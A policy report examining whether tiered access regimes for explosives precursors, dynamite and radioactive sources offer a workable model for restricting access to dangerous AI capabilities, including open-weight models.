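# Tiered access to hazardous materials and tools as a model for AI

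## What tiered access means and what is claimed for AI

Ammonium nitrate is a common fertilizer and also an ingredient of explosives. An annex to *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's law on explosives precursors, sets a limit on what the public can buy. (A precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that someone can also turn into an explosive or a drug.) Gardeners and other members of the public can buy products in which ammonium nitrate supplies no more than 16% nitrogen by weight, which the Norwegian fertilizer maker Yara says is equivalent to 45.7% ammonium nitrate. They may not buy, import, possess or use anything stronger, though a farmer who needs it for the farm still can.

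The Regulation also protects the access it still allows. Article 4 generally bars member states from adding their own restrictions on these chemicals to prevent homemade explosives, unless EU law provides for them.

A tiered access regime is a set of rules that leaves most versions of a thing open to the public and puts stricter conditions on the more dangerous ones. Each level, with its own conditions of access, is a tier. Governments run such regimes for firearms, radioactive sources, pathogens, pesticides and fertilizer. AI companies and policy researchers have borrowed the idea for AI models, and people disagree about how well it applies there.

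### The working parts

The regimes combine six kinds of measure, and few use all of them. A threshold is a measurable line between tiers, such as the 16% nitrogen limit. A check on the person can require a licence, a background check or proof of a professional need. Records or reports of sales leave a trail for investigators or warn the authorities before anything has happened. Reformulation changes the widely sold version of a product to make it harder to misuse. A ban closes a tier to the public or to everyone. A limit on instructions restricts knowledge of how to make or use the dangerous version, but does not restrict the materials.

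The fertilizer rules combine several of these parts. The threshold determines which bags a shop may sell freely. Business customers who want the stronger material sign a statement saying how they intend to use it. Sellers must report suspicious transactions, and the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), a summary of the law, lists both this reporting and limiting public access as aims. A member state may license private buyers for some other precursors on the list, but not for ammonium nitrate.

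Limits on sharing instructions are more familiar from biology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, points out that scientists do not openly share protocols for making bioweapons, and that people with access to such material are vetted and continuously monitored. The paper's reason is that a "cookbook" cannot be withdrawn once it is published. These limits matter for AI because an AI model also consists of information.

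### Model weights, hosted models and open-weight models

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. The developer starts with a model that produces nonsense, runs it on huge amounts of data, and lets an automatic procedure adjust the weights a little at a time until the output improves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Producing the weights takes a great deal of computing, but they can be copied like any other large file, and whoever holds a copy can run the model and alter it.

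How much control a provider has over a model after release depends largely on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Users send requests through a website or an app and receive answers, but the weights stay in the data centre. The provider can therefore watch what people do with the model and intervene. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit how much each customer gets, detect unusual activity, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or withdraw the model.

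An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can then inspect, modify and run the model on their own equipment, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The developer's tools for intervening do not work on a downloaded copy. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that this has much effect in practice. They cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

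Open-source software gives the public everything needed to study and rebuild a program, whereas developers of open-weight models often withhold the training data or the full code. An outsider can then use and change the finished model but can't recreate it from scratch. This difference matters less for controlling misuse than it might seem, since Özcan and colleagues identify the weights as the component a user needs to repurpose a model.

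People want a model's weights, even when a hosted model answers the same questions, in large part because they want control. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be the user's property; a company lets people use a hosted model for the time being, under its own rules. Alexander's case against open weights is that nobody can act as gatekeeper for a downloaded model, and that a developer who trains a model not to hack cannot stop a stranger from retraining it to do so.

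A developer can also choose an arrangement between the two, such as withholding some components or letting only approved applicants download the model. Meta tried restricted downloads with its LLaMA language model in early 2023, giving the weights to academic researchers and others case by case. About a week later, someone leaked the weights, and they became publicly available.

Fertilizer grades differ in concentration, but it is less obvious what should count as a "version" of an AI model. Versions could be a smaller, weaker model and a stronger one, the same model with more or fewer built-in refusals, or the same model offered to some people as a hosted service and to others as a download. The access schemes that companies run in 2026 mostly cover hosted models, while the sharpest public dispute is about downloads, and an argument about one may not apply to the other.

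### What "democratizing AI" can mean

Supporters of wide access often talk of "democratizing AI", a phrase that covers several aims. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four of them.

Democratizing use means that more people can use AI, as when Microsoft promised to take it "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all". Democratizing development means that more people can build and change it. Stability AI, for example, let anyone download its image generator Stable Diffusion, and over a thousand volunteers built BLOOM, a language model designed to work in 46 languages. Democratizing profits means sharing them more widely. This could be done through ordinary taxation or a "windfall clause", under which a company commits in advance to give away part of any profits that exceed a substantial share of world output, for example 1%. Democratizing governance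 means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, including who gets access to what. One method is a citizens' assembly, whose organisers choose members by lot and brief them with expert help.

A tiered regime would restrict shared use only at the top. Most people could use most models, but only vetted people could use the most dangerous ones. The regime would restrict shared development more, because people need a model's weights to be fully free to alter it, and a tier offered only as a hosted service withholds the weights even from approved users. Shared profits need not suffer directly, since a government can tax an AI company whether or not it publishes its weights, but they may suffer indirectly. In a joint statement that Xinhua reported in July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups argued that open weights strengthen competition and keep the economic benefits from gathering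 in a few hands.

Shared governance differs from the others because it may produce a tiered regime. Seger and colleagues cite legal restrictions on certain medicines, treaties on nuclear weapons and the regulation of hazardous laboratories as cases where limits on access can match what a society wants. They also show how the benefits of a closed tool can be widely shared. An AI system for discovering drugs is directly useful to a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, and someone could repurpose it to find new toxins. A society could keep the tool in a controlled setting and make the resulting medicines available to anyone who needs them. But not every set of tiers is democratic, since a company that sets them by itself restricts use without sharing control.

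The paper is rather critical of the word "democratization" by its end, and suggests that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say something like "broad accessibility". Usage has since moved the other way, towards restricted access. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) names "democratized access" as a guiding principle and says that identity checks will help determine who gets the more advanced capabilities. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan of the same month uses the heading "Democratizing cyber defense" for a programme that supplies models to trusted defenders through graduated tiers. This is an example of trusted access, in which vetted users get AI capabilities withheld from the general public. The scheme may be sensible, but it restricts use, whereas "democratized access" used to mean availability to everyone.

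### The claim, and two ways of reading it

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded standards for handling dangerous biological materials. Biosafety levels mainly govern how a laboratory handles a germ, and Anthropic's levels likewise began as precautions for the developer. Later proposals focus more on who may have access. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks developers of such tools to match the conditions of access to each tool's level of risk. Özcan and colleagues propose letting credentialed researchers download some models that are too risky for general release, an arrangement they take from biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank.

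Toh and Jain state the idea most formally. They separate the question of how capable a system may become from the question of who may have a given capability, which arguments about open and closed AI tend to confuse. To decide who may have a capability, they propose three tiers, one for learning, one for research and development, and one for the most capable "frontier" systems. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy (how far it acts without human approval), the stakes of the field it works in, and an indicator that combines its declared use with its safety record. Each factor is matched to a tier, and the system is placed in the highest of these. A tutoring program with frontier-level hacking ability would therefore be in the top tier, however harmless its stated purpose.

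They then write X for the breadth of access, running from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously), and require that

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

where C stands for capability, A for autonomy, D for the stakes of the domain and S for the usage and safety indicator. B is the widest access the regime permits. It may never rise as C, A or D rises, and it may never fall as demonstrated safety improves. Unrestricted open-weight release corresponds to X = 1 at every level of capability, a flat line where the authors want a falling one. The formula fixes which way the line slopes; how steeply it falls, and where, is left to a regulator's tolerance for risk.

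Few people object to the lower tiers. Some had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models, but in July 2026 it wrote that it had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". The companies that signed the joint statement concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The two sides disagree about models with a mass-harm capability, meaning one that could help a few people kill or injure many, or disable vital systems. The signatories hold that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Anthropic wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for safety before release.

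OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that public access to general, safeguarded models "can coexist with more granular controls" on the riskier capabilities. This report examines the claim that the history of hazardous goods supports this hopeful view. Societies already allow broad access to ordinary versions of dangerous things while restricting the most dangerous tier, so, on this view, they can do the same with AI.

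That "can" is ambiguous. On a weak reading, the claim is that such a regime is possible in principle, which answers people who think the choice is all or nothing. A government could restrict the top tier and still leave the lower tiers open. A single working example would show that the two policies are compatible, and it would not matter much whether the example had prevented any deaths.

On a strong reading, the existing regimes are evidence that a tiered regime would work for AI, meaning it would keep mass-harm capabilities away from people who would use them while nearly everyone else carries on as before. Much more has to be true for this reading to hold. The existing regimes must have reduced harm, rather than harm having been rare for some other reason, such as few people wanting to commit it. Whatever made those regimes effective must also be present for AI.

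*Superintelligence Strategy* comes close to the strong reading. It says that export controls on the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons "helped make WMD catastrophes rare in history", and that export controls could help prevent AI catastrophes too. It mainly compares enriched uranium with advanced AI chips, both of which are physical and hard to make. The chips are a chokepoint, meaning that users cannot do without them and few companies can produce them, so rules can be enforced at the point of supply. A seller would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, and inspectors would check that the chips were in the locations recorded in the paperwork.

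For model weights, the same paper instead proposes an international agreement not to release models that match an expert's skill in virology, because nobody can recall such a model once it is public. The strong reading therefore covers at least two proposals, tracking objects and keeping a file from getting out, and the record of uranium controls bears more directly on the first.

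## Dynamite and the first explosives licences

Governments had to decide who could own dynamite decades before anyone enriched uranium. Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist and manufacturer, patented it in Britain and Sweden in 1867. Its active ingredient, nitroglycerine, was already on sale and much stronger than gunpowder, but a knock could make it explode. An explosion at the family's works had killed Nobel's younger brother in 1864. Nobel found that a porous earth would soak up the liquid to form a solid that workers could carry fairly safely and set off with a detonator.

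Miners, quarrymen and railway builders soon adopted dynamite, and farmers used it to clear stumps and boulders. American farmers could buy it at hardware stores well into the twentieth century. In Britain, any private person could keep 15 pounds (about 7 kg) of it until 1883. The Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, complained about this in the House of Commons, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

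### The bombings

The Fenians, Irish republicans who drew much of their money and organisation from the United States, bombed British cities from 1881 to 1885. Their first bomb, at a barracks in Salford, killed a seven-year-old boy. Bombs on the London Underground in October 1883 injured about 70 people. On 24 January 1885, "Dynamite Saturday", bombs went off at the Tower of London and in the Houses of Parliament, injuring several people but killing nobody. Other attacks failed. A period account in Victorian London's *Dynamite outrages* describes sixteen packets of dynamite, with a fuse attached, found in Trafalgar Square. The writer thought they could have brought down Nelson's Column.

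The campaign frightened far more people than it killed. Apart from the boy in Salford, the dead were mainly bombers, including three who blew themselves up at London Bridge in December 1884. An earlier gunpowder attack had done more harm. In 1867, the year of Nobel's patent, Fenians blew a hole in the wall of Clerkenwell Prison in a failed attempt to free one of their leaders. They used too much gunpowder, killing twelve people and injuring over a hundred, according to Past Tense's *Today in London's rebel past* (2016).

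On 4 May 1886, someone threw a dynamite bomb at police who were breaking up a labour rally in Chicago's Haymarket Square. Seven policemen and at least four civilians died, some of them from the shooting that followed. Nobody established who threw the bomb, but Illinois hanged four anarchists for it the next year.

The Paris bombings began in March 1892, when an anarchist known as Ravachol attacked the homes of a judge and a prosecutor. In November, a bomb that Émile Henry had left at a mining company's office went off in a police station, killing five people. Auguste Vaillant threw a bomb into the Chamber of Deputies in December 1893, injuring dozens, and Henry bombed a railway café in February 1894, killing one person and injuring about twenty. The bombings killed roughly ten people in total.

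### How an industrial product reached the bombers

In *Power to the People* (2020), the international security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin gives a general account of how violent groups get new weapons. She distinguishes closed technological revolutions from open ones. In a closed revolution, such as the one that produced nuclear weapons, states or elites control who gets the technology. In an open one, anybody can buy it, use it and think of new purposes for it.

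Dynamite is Cronin's first detailed case of an open revolution. Nobel tried to control production through patents and his own factories, but competitors mixed nitroglycerine with other stabilisers, and as many as 125 varieties appeared. Governments hesitated to restrict a product that mining and railway companies wanted. Dynamite was too shattering and unstable for long-range artillery, so armies had little use for it, and small groups worked out how to make weapons from it before the military did. Cronin argues that violent groups tend to adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use and easy to carry, and counts drones, 3-D printing and artificial intelligence among them.

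Reviewers of Cronin's book have mostly praised its history and disputed its theory. In *Roundtable XII-14*, a set of reviews of the book (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Deborah Avant argues that nearly all the features that make a technology attractive to terrorists also make it useful to everyone else. A government can therefore use a list of those features to tell that trouble is likely, but the list is little help in deciding which users or versions to restrict, as a tiered system must. Avant also thinks Cronin trusts states too much, since new technology helps governments do harm as well.

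Avant also wonders why the book examines dynamite and the AK-47 rifle rather than other weapons, and calls this a quibble. It seems more serious than that, because both weapons spread to violent groups, and a test of the theory would also need cheap, portable, popular technologies that such groups ignored.

### Britain licenses the building, then the buyer

Britain already had an explosives law when the Fenian campaign began, but it was meant to prevent accidents. The *Explosives Act 1875* let people keep up to 30 pounds of gunpowder for private use. Anyone who wanted more needed a licensed store or registered premises. Section 15, as printed in the Irish Statute Book's *Explosives Act, 1875*, required the local council to grant a store licence if the site, construction and amount met the rules, for a fee of at most five shillings. To register premises, a person gave a name and occupation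 and paid no more than a shilling a year.

The council therefore checked the building but not the applicant. Harcourt pointed out that a man then in custody in Birmingham for making nitroglycerine could, if released, insist on registering to keep 60 pounds of dynamite. The limit for private use applied to each person, so ten people in one lodging house could lawfully hold 150 pounds between them.

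Arrests in the first days of April 1883 changed the law. According to Hansard, Harcourt told the Commons on 5 April that at one that morning police in London had caught a man from Birmingham with about 90 kg of liquid, believed to be nitroglycerine, in rubber bags. Harcourt introduced the Explosive Substances Bill on 9 April. The Spectator reported that both Houses passed it before eleven that night and that it received Royal Assent the next morning.

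The new Act created criminal offences rather than licences. Causing an explosion likely to endanger life or seriously damage property was now punishable by up to life in prison, even if nobody was hurt. Conspiring to cause one, or possessing explosives with intent to do harm, carried up to twenty years, and British subjects were liable for what they did abroad. Under Section 4, which went furthest, anyone who made or held explosives in circumstances that raised a reasonable suspicion faced up to fourteen years unless they could show a lawful purpose. Harcourt compared this to the existing rule for people caught at night with housebreaking tools. No prosecution could go ahead without the Attorney General's consent.

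The Act also counted the ingredients of explosives as explosives. Lord Salisbury, who led the opposition in the Lords, objected that these included sulphuric acid, alcohol, sawdust and a chemical that photographers used, and that Parliament was writing permanent law in a panic. According to Hansard, the Lord Chancellor replied that a law that did not cover uncombined ingredients would be useless. He added that the current conspiracy might pass, but the substances would remain just as easy to make and misuse. The Act is still in force. Governments took much longer to build systematic controls on the sale of these ingredients.

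A few weeks later, the government introduced a licence for buyers, which attracted less notice. It used existing powers to issue Orders in Council, a form of executive regulation. Anyone who stored dynamite or kept it for private use now needed a free certificate from the police or the magistrates stating that they were a proper person to have it. In May 1883, Harcourt was asked whether criminals had been buying from dealers. According to Hansard, he answered that the fault of the old law was precisely that "we do not know how persons become possessed of that explosive". The certificates would at least produce a register of holders.

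The new rules did not cover gunpowder, because a statute already governed it. One gunpowder maker promptly sent its customers a trade circular pointing this out.

### Germany's general permit

Germany took a more systematic approach the following year. The Reichstag held the first and second readings of its bill on 13 May 1884 and the third on 15 May, according to the index of its official proceedings, the Reichstagsprotokolle. The law of 9 June required police permission to make, sell, possess or import explosives. Makers and sellers had to keep a register. The authorities could revoke a permit at any time, and refused applicants had fourteen days to appeal.

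The penalties applied to people who had shown no violent intent. Under the law as printed in Schlusser (1904), *Die bau- und feuerpolizeilichen Vorschriften im Grossh. Baden*, a handbook of building and fire regulations in the state of Baden, anyone caught with explosives who could not show a permit faced three months to two years in prison. The missing permit was enough in Germany, without the suspicious circumstances that British prosecutors had to point to.

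In Baden an applicant told the district office which explosives they wanted, where they would keep or use them, and the largest weight they would have at one time. Sellers could supply only permit holders, and at the end of each month they closed their registers and sent the office a copy. These rules, too, exempted gunpowder and other explosives used mainly for shooting.

### Why the United States waited until 1970

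The United States had a great deal of dynamite and suffered the Haymarket bombing, but Congress passed no comparable law. Crime and public safety were chiefly matters for the states. The Spectator noted that Pennsylvania's Senate passed a bill in May 1883 to prohibit making and selling explosives, under severe penalties. The US Senate responded to Dynamite Saturday with a resolution expressing abhorrence, according to a telegram in the Wairarapa Daily Times' *Dynamite Outrages*.

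The U.S. Congress (1917) created the first federal explosives licence in an act passed that October, which applied only "when the United States is at war". Makers, sellers, buyers, importers and exporters all needed licences from the Bureau of Mines, and an ordinary buyer paid 25 cents for one. Sellers had to record every customer, quantity and date. The bureau could refuse anyone it had reason to think disloyal or hostile to the country, and a refused applicant could appeal to the Council of National Defense.

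Miners and quarrymen did not need their own licences. A licensed foreman could give workers the explosives they needed for a job, and had to make sure they returned any they didn't use. Harcourt had hoped for a similar system in British mines, with the owner storing the dynamite and issuing it daily. Hosted AI models work in a similar way, because users can do their work with the model without having a copy of it.

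The licensing ended with the First World War. In 1927, a Michigan farmer named Andrew Kehoe blew up a school in the town of Bath with explosives of a kind that farmers bought to clear land. More than 40 people died, most of them children. Congress still did not create a permanent federal licence. It revived the wartime licensing in December 1941 for the Second World War.

A wave of political bombings led to proposals for new federal explosives laws. Between January 1969 and mid-April 1970, the United States had 4,330 bombings, which killed 43 people and injured 384, according to Treasury figures cited by Williams (1971) in *Organized Crime Control Act of 1970*. In *Statement About Legislative Proposals Concerning Explosives*, Nixon (1970) asked Congress to create new federal crimes and increase penalties, but said the purpose was "not to displace State or local authority".

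Title XI of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-452* (1970) went further and required manufacturers, importers and dealers to get federal licences. Users needed a federal permit if they obtained explosives through interstate commerce. Buyers who stayed within one state didn't need that permit until Congress changed the rule in 2002, an exemption that reflected the old reluctance to interfere with the states.

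### What the licences achieved

Licensing did not shut down the legitimate trade. Joseph Cowen, a member of Parliament, suggested in May 1883 that sales of explosives had halved in some mining districts. Harcourt replied that the complaints came almost entirely from manufacturers, not from users. Neither produced figures, but miners and quarrymen in Britain and Germany went on using dynamite for decades. The Spectator's *The Dynamite Bill* had suggested that if the Act failed, the state could buy every dynamite factory and become the only maker and owner. The government never did so. This is decent support for the weak reading of the claim about AI, which is only that restriction and wide use are compatible.

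The evidence that licences saved lives is much thinner. Most of the best-known attacks in Britain, including the Underground bombs and Dynamite Saturday, came after certificates were introduced. A British certificate could do little to stop bombers who didn't depend on British shops. The Birmingham group had made its own nitroglycerine, and in February 1884 police found American-made dynamite in bags left at London railway stations.

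Policing has a better claim than the 1883 Act to some of the credit. The police caught the Birmingham group before the Act existed. The prosecution said the Act did not apply to them, and a court convicted them of treason-felony, an older offence. By the usual account, the case began when an employee of a chemical wholesaler reported unusually large orders to the police. This was in effect a suspicious-transaction report, though no law required one.

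Section 4 probably did help the police, since they could now arrest someone over unexplained explosives without proving a plot. But informers, arrests and the deaths of the London Bridge bombers were also weakening the campaign. Irish nationalists then gained a more promising political route when Gladstone, as prime minister, introduced a bill for Irish self-government in April 1886. The bill came more than a year after the last big attacks, so it may better explain why the bombing did not resume than why it stopped.

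The effect of explosives controls is just as hard to judge in France. Ravachol's associates stole their dynamite from a quarry, a legitimate user, and Henry built his own bombs. The government tightened the law on possessing explosives in December 1893, and the bombings had largely stopped by the summer of 1894. But it also passed laws against anarchist publications and associations, and many anarchists were moving into trade unions. That June, an Italian anarchist killed President Carnot with a knife.

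Licensing was also limited because the British certificates, the Baden rules and the American law of 1970 all treated gunpowder more leniently than dynamite. The American law exempted small amounts of black powder, the traditional form of gunpowder. When Congress voted in the 1970s to widen that exemption beyond five pounds, the Justice Department reported that black powder was used in over half of non-military bombings, according to a White House memo in the Ford Library. The Treasury recommended a veto, but President Ford signed the bill. A good share of the attacks therefore used an explosive from the less restricted tier, though it is unclear whether bombers had switched to it because of the licences or had preferred it all along.

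The British and French records show no measurable effect of licensing on deaths. The laws coincided with arrests, spying and political change, and the bombs killed so few people that even a licence that stopped half of all plots would be hard to detect in the death count.

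## Setting tiers by quantity: radioactive materials

Britain's old limit on dynamite applied to each person, so ten lodgers could lawfully keep 150 pounds of it in one house. Regulators of radioactive materials also set limits by amount, but they compare materials on a common scale and add up what a holder keeps in one place.

Hospitals treat tumours with radioactive material, road builders use gauges that contain it to check how firmly the soil is packed, and one common type of smoke detector holds a speck of americium-241. Much larger amounts can kill a person standing nearby. Someone could also build a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and forces people to leave the area until crews clean it up.

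### The danger value

Activity, written A, is the number of atoms in a sample that decay each second. Its unit is the becquerel, or one decay per second. A becquerel is tiny, so regulators usually work in kilobecquerels (thousands) or terabecquerels (trillions).

Activity alone doesn't show how dangerous a material is, because some materials give off much more harmful radiation than others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that writes nuclear safety standards, therefore gives each material a danger value, D. The IAEA's *Dangerous Quantities of Radioactive Material (D-Values)* (2006) defines D as the quantity that, if nobody controlled it, could kill someone or cause a permanent injury that lowers their quality of life. The agency calculated D for more than 400 materials by considering possible accidents, such as a person carrying a source in a pocket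 or a fire spreading it as smoke that people breathe in.

Teaching slides from the ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, give D as 0.03 terabecquerels for cobalt-60 and 60 terabecquerels for nickel-63, which emits only weak radiation. A dangerous source therefore requires 2,000 times as much activity from nickel-63 as from cobalt-60.

Dividing A by D gives a number that means much the same for every material. At A/D = 1, a source is just large enough to be dangerous. A typical smoke detector contains about 37 kilobecquerels of americium-241, and D for americium-241 is 0.06 terabecquerels, or 60 billion becquerels. The detector's ratio is

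A/D = 37,000 ÷ 60,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000006

or about 6 in 10 million. Someone would need some 1.6 million detectors to reach A/D = 1.

The IAEA uses this ratio to sort sources into five categories, with Category 1 the most dangerous. The last column of the table below repeats the smoke detector calculation for each category.

| Category | A/D | Typical sources | Smoke detectors with the same activity |
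|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Cancer-treatment machines, generators powered by radioactive heat | 1.6 billion or more |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Devices for photographing the inside of welds | 16 million to 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | Some fixed factory gauges | 1.6 million to 16 million |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Portable soil gauges | 16,000 to 1.6 million |
| 5 | Below 0.01, down to the exempt amount | Small implants for treating tumours | Under 16,000 |

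According to the US Department of Energy's *Categorization of Radioactive Sealed Sources*, being close to an unshielded Category 1 amount would probably kill a person within a few minutes to an hour. A Category 3 source could permanently injure someone who handled it for some hours, and a Category 5 source could not permanently injure anyone. The IAEA's Code of Conduct, a set of voluntary commitments by governments, covers Categories 1 to 3.

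When a holder keeps several sources together, the regulator adds up their ratios:

total = A₁/D₁ + A₂/D₂ + A₃/D₃ + …

Suppose a hospital storeroom contains a caesium-137 source with a ratio of 6 and a cobalt-60 source with a ratio of 5. Each source is in Category 3, but their total of 11 puts the storeroom in Category 2. American regulators have used the same method with a different divisor. Guidance from North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS, divides each amount by a legal "quantity of concern" and calls for increased controls if the sum is more than 1.

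The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* bases the scale's categories mainly on "deterministic" health effects, which are injuries such as radiation burns that appear above a certain dose and get worse as the dose rises. The categories hardly reflect the small extra risk of cancer from a low dose or the cost of cleaning up a city.

### The American tiers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares responsibility for regulating radioactive materials with "Agreement States", which regulate most of these materials within their borders. Their rules are tiered, with stricter conditions as the amount and danger of the material increase.

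The lowest tier is exempt products, such as smoke detectors and self-luminous watches. Anyone can buy these without a licence, although the company that distributes them needs one. A separate exemption covers small amounts of material outside such products, but the rules forbid combining exempt amounts into a source that exceeds the limit. The NRC's *Exemptions From Licensing, General Licenses, and Distribution of Byproduct Material* (2007) reported that a systematic review of the exemptions found no significant problems and that the public's likely exposure was in line with the commission's policy.

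The next tier is the general licence. A regulation grants it to everyone who meets certain conditions, so a factory that installs a suitable gauge has a licence without applying for one. The factory must still look after the gauge, dispose of it properly and, for some types of device, register it.

Users of stronger or less standard sources need a specific licence, and a regulator reviews each named applicant's application. The NRC (2026) counted about 2,700 of its own specific licences in May, while 40 Agreement States regulated roughly 20,000 licence holders. Indiana became the 41st such state on 30 September and took over 213 licences (gHale, 2026, *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials*).

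Categories 1 and 2 carry extra security duties. The NRC first imposed many of these by order after the September 11, 2001 attacks, then wrote them into its regulations (NRC, 2013). Anyone with unescorted access to the material must pass a background investigation that includes fingerprints and an FBI records check. The holder must be able to detect and respond to an intruder, and must plan with the local police. These duties cover about 80,000 quantities of material, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026).

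Since 2009, the National Source Tracking System has also tracked individual Category 1 and 2 sources. A holder must report making, sending, receiving or disposing of one by the end of the next working day, and must check its inventory against the system every year. The thresholds follow the IAEA's ratios. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Category 2 starts at 0.6 terabecquerels (10 times D) for americium-241, and Category 1 starts at 60 terabecquerels (1,000 times D).

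### The source that nobody was watching

The worst accident with a lost source happened in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987. A private radiotherapy clinic had moved out of its building about two years earlier and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137. The clinic did not tell the licensing authority, although its licence required it to. In September 1987, two men removed the part that held the source and sold it to a junkyard for scrap. The caesium was a powder that glowed blue in the dark, and the junkyard's owner showed it to family and friends and gave some of it away.

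People fell ill, and the owner's wife suspected the powder. She took what remained to a health office, where a visiting physicist identified it as radioactive on 29 September, sixteen days after the men had removed the source. Four people died within weeks, including the owner's wife and a six-year-old girl. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them. Crews demolished several houses and took away about 3,500 cubic metres of waste.

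The source had an activity of about 51 terabecquerels. D for caesium-137 is 0.1 terabecquerels, so the ratio was around 500, well into Category 2. The modern scale would therefore have put this source in one of the guarded tiers. The ratio doesn't predict the death toll, because D measures whether a source can badly hurt somebody, not how many people will come near it.

Brazil had also licensed the source. The problem was that the authority had no working way to notice that the holder had stopped looking after it, not that a threshold was missing. A tracking system with a yearly inventory check directly addresses that failure, at least for sources above its threshold.

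### The undercover tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested American licensing three times with invented companies.

In 2007, the NRC gave one of these companies a genuine licence within 28 days. Suppliers then agreed to sell it enough portable gauges to reach a Category 3 quantity, although each gauge held far less than that. GAO had also applied to Maryland, an Agreement State, but withdrew the application when state officials said they would visit the company before deciding. The NRC later told its reviewers to visit applicants they did not know before licensing them.

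The visits seem to have helped, but not enough. In 2016, regulators turned away two of GAO's three invented companies and licensed the third. Two vendors each committed to sell that company a Category 3 source, and the two sources together would have reached Category 2, according to a passage from GAO's findings in the Washington Free Beacon's *Investigators Fool U.S. Nuke Agency Into Providing Material for ‘Dirty Bomb’*.

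GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reported that in the third test, the agency's companies, which had no valid licence, completed purchases of a Category 3 quantity from each of two vendors. Investigators refused the deliveries, and the material was returned safely. The rules required sellers to verify a buyer's licence with the regulator for Categories 1 and 2 but not for Category 3.

All three tests showed that smaller purchases can add up to a higher category. The gauges in the 2007 test would together have reached Category 3, and the later tests showed that Category 3 purchases could add up to Category 2. The regulator sums ratios for material in one place, but a vendor sees only its own order, and the tracking system does not cover Category 3. A buyer could therefore reach the guarded tier in steps without anyone adding up the total. Harcourt's lodgers legally used a similar gap.

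GAO also thinks the scale understates the danger of Category 3. It estimates that a dirty bomb containing a Category 3 quantity alone could cause billions of dollars in damage, and it has criticised the security rules for leaving out clean-up costs and deaths in chaotic evacuations. This seems right to me, because D is based on injuries to people near a source, and an attacker who wants to empty a business district may need much less than a lethal amount.

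GAO asked the NRC to make vendors verify Category 3 licences immediately. The NRC agreed with the aim, and its staff drafted a rule in December 2022. In March 2024, the commissioners announced that they were "unable to reach a decision" on the draft (Federal Register, 2024), so it lapsed. GAO also asked for licences that are harder to forge. As of March 2026, the NRC had taken no further action on verification and had put off part of the work on forgery, which it expected to finish in early 2027.

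Nobody is known to have exploded a dirty bomb. Chechen separatists left a container of caesium in a Moscow park in 1995 and told journalists where to find it, but they did not scatter it. Controls may partly explain the absence of attacks with Category 1 and 2 material, but they can hardly explain it for Category 3, since GAO got past them in each of its three tests over fifteen years. A better explanation is that few people tried. That weakens the case for the strong version of the claim about AI, that existing regimes are evidence that tiers prevent mass harm.

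### Where the rules stand in 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations, with final rules due by 23 November 2026. Two of the resulting proposals would loosen the tiers.

The NRC's April 2026 proposal covers Categories 1 and 2. Holders would no longer have to reinvestigate people with unescorted access every ten years, check every week that Category 2 material is still there, or run a programme to maintain and test their alarms. They would have to coordinate with the local police every three years instead of every year, unless something changed at the site. They would still have to immediately detect any attempt to remove Category 1 material.

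The NRC says that no reinvestigation since 2013 has led a holder to revoke anyone's access. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the prospect of another check may discourage some people from misbehaving or staying in the job. The NRC has a better argument about the weekly checks, which is that crews use many Category 2 devices every day and would notice if one were missing. But that argument doesn't apply to a device that sits in a storeroom for months.

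The May proposal would create "standard general licences" for portable gauges, the devices that GAO arranged to buy in 2007, and some other equipment. A user would register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the conditions, without the review required for a specific licence. The proposal would also end the annual reports that distributors of exempt products send to the NRC, which says it could still get the information.

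The NRC estimates that the May proposal would save industry, the states and itself about $3 million in total. If a dirty bomb caused $1 billion in damage, a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the chance of one such attack would cancel that saving. The real rise may well be smaller, since each gauge contains little material, but the margin is small.

As of 1 September, final versions of both proposals were due on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). That is four months after the president's deadline.

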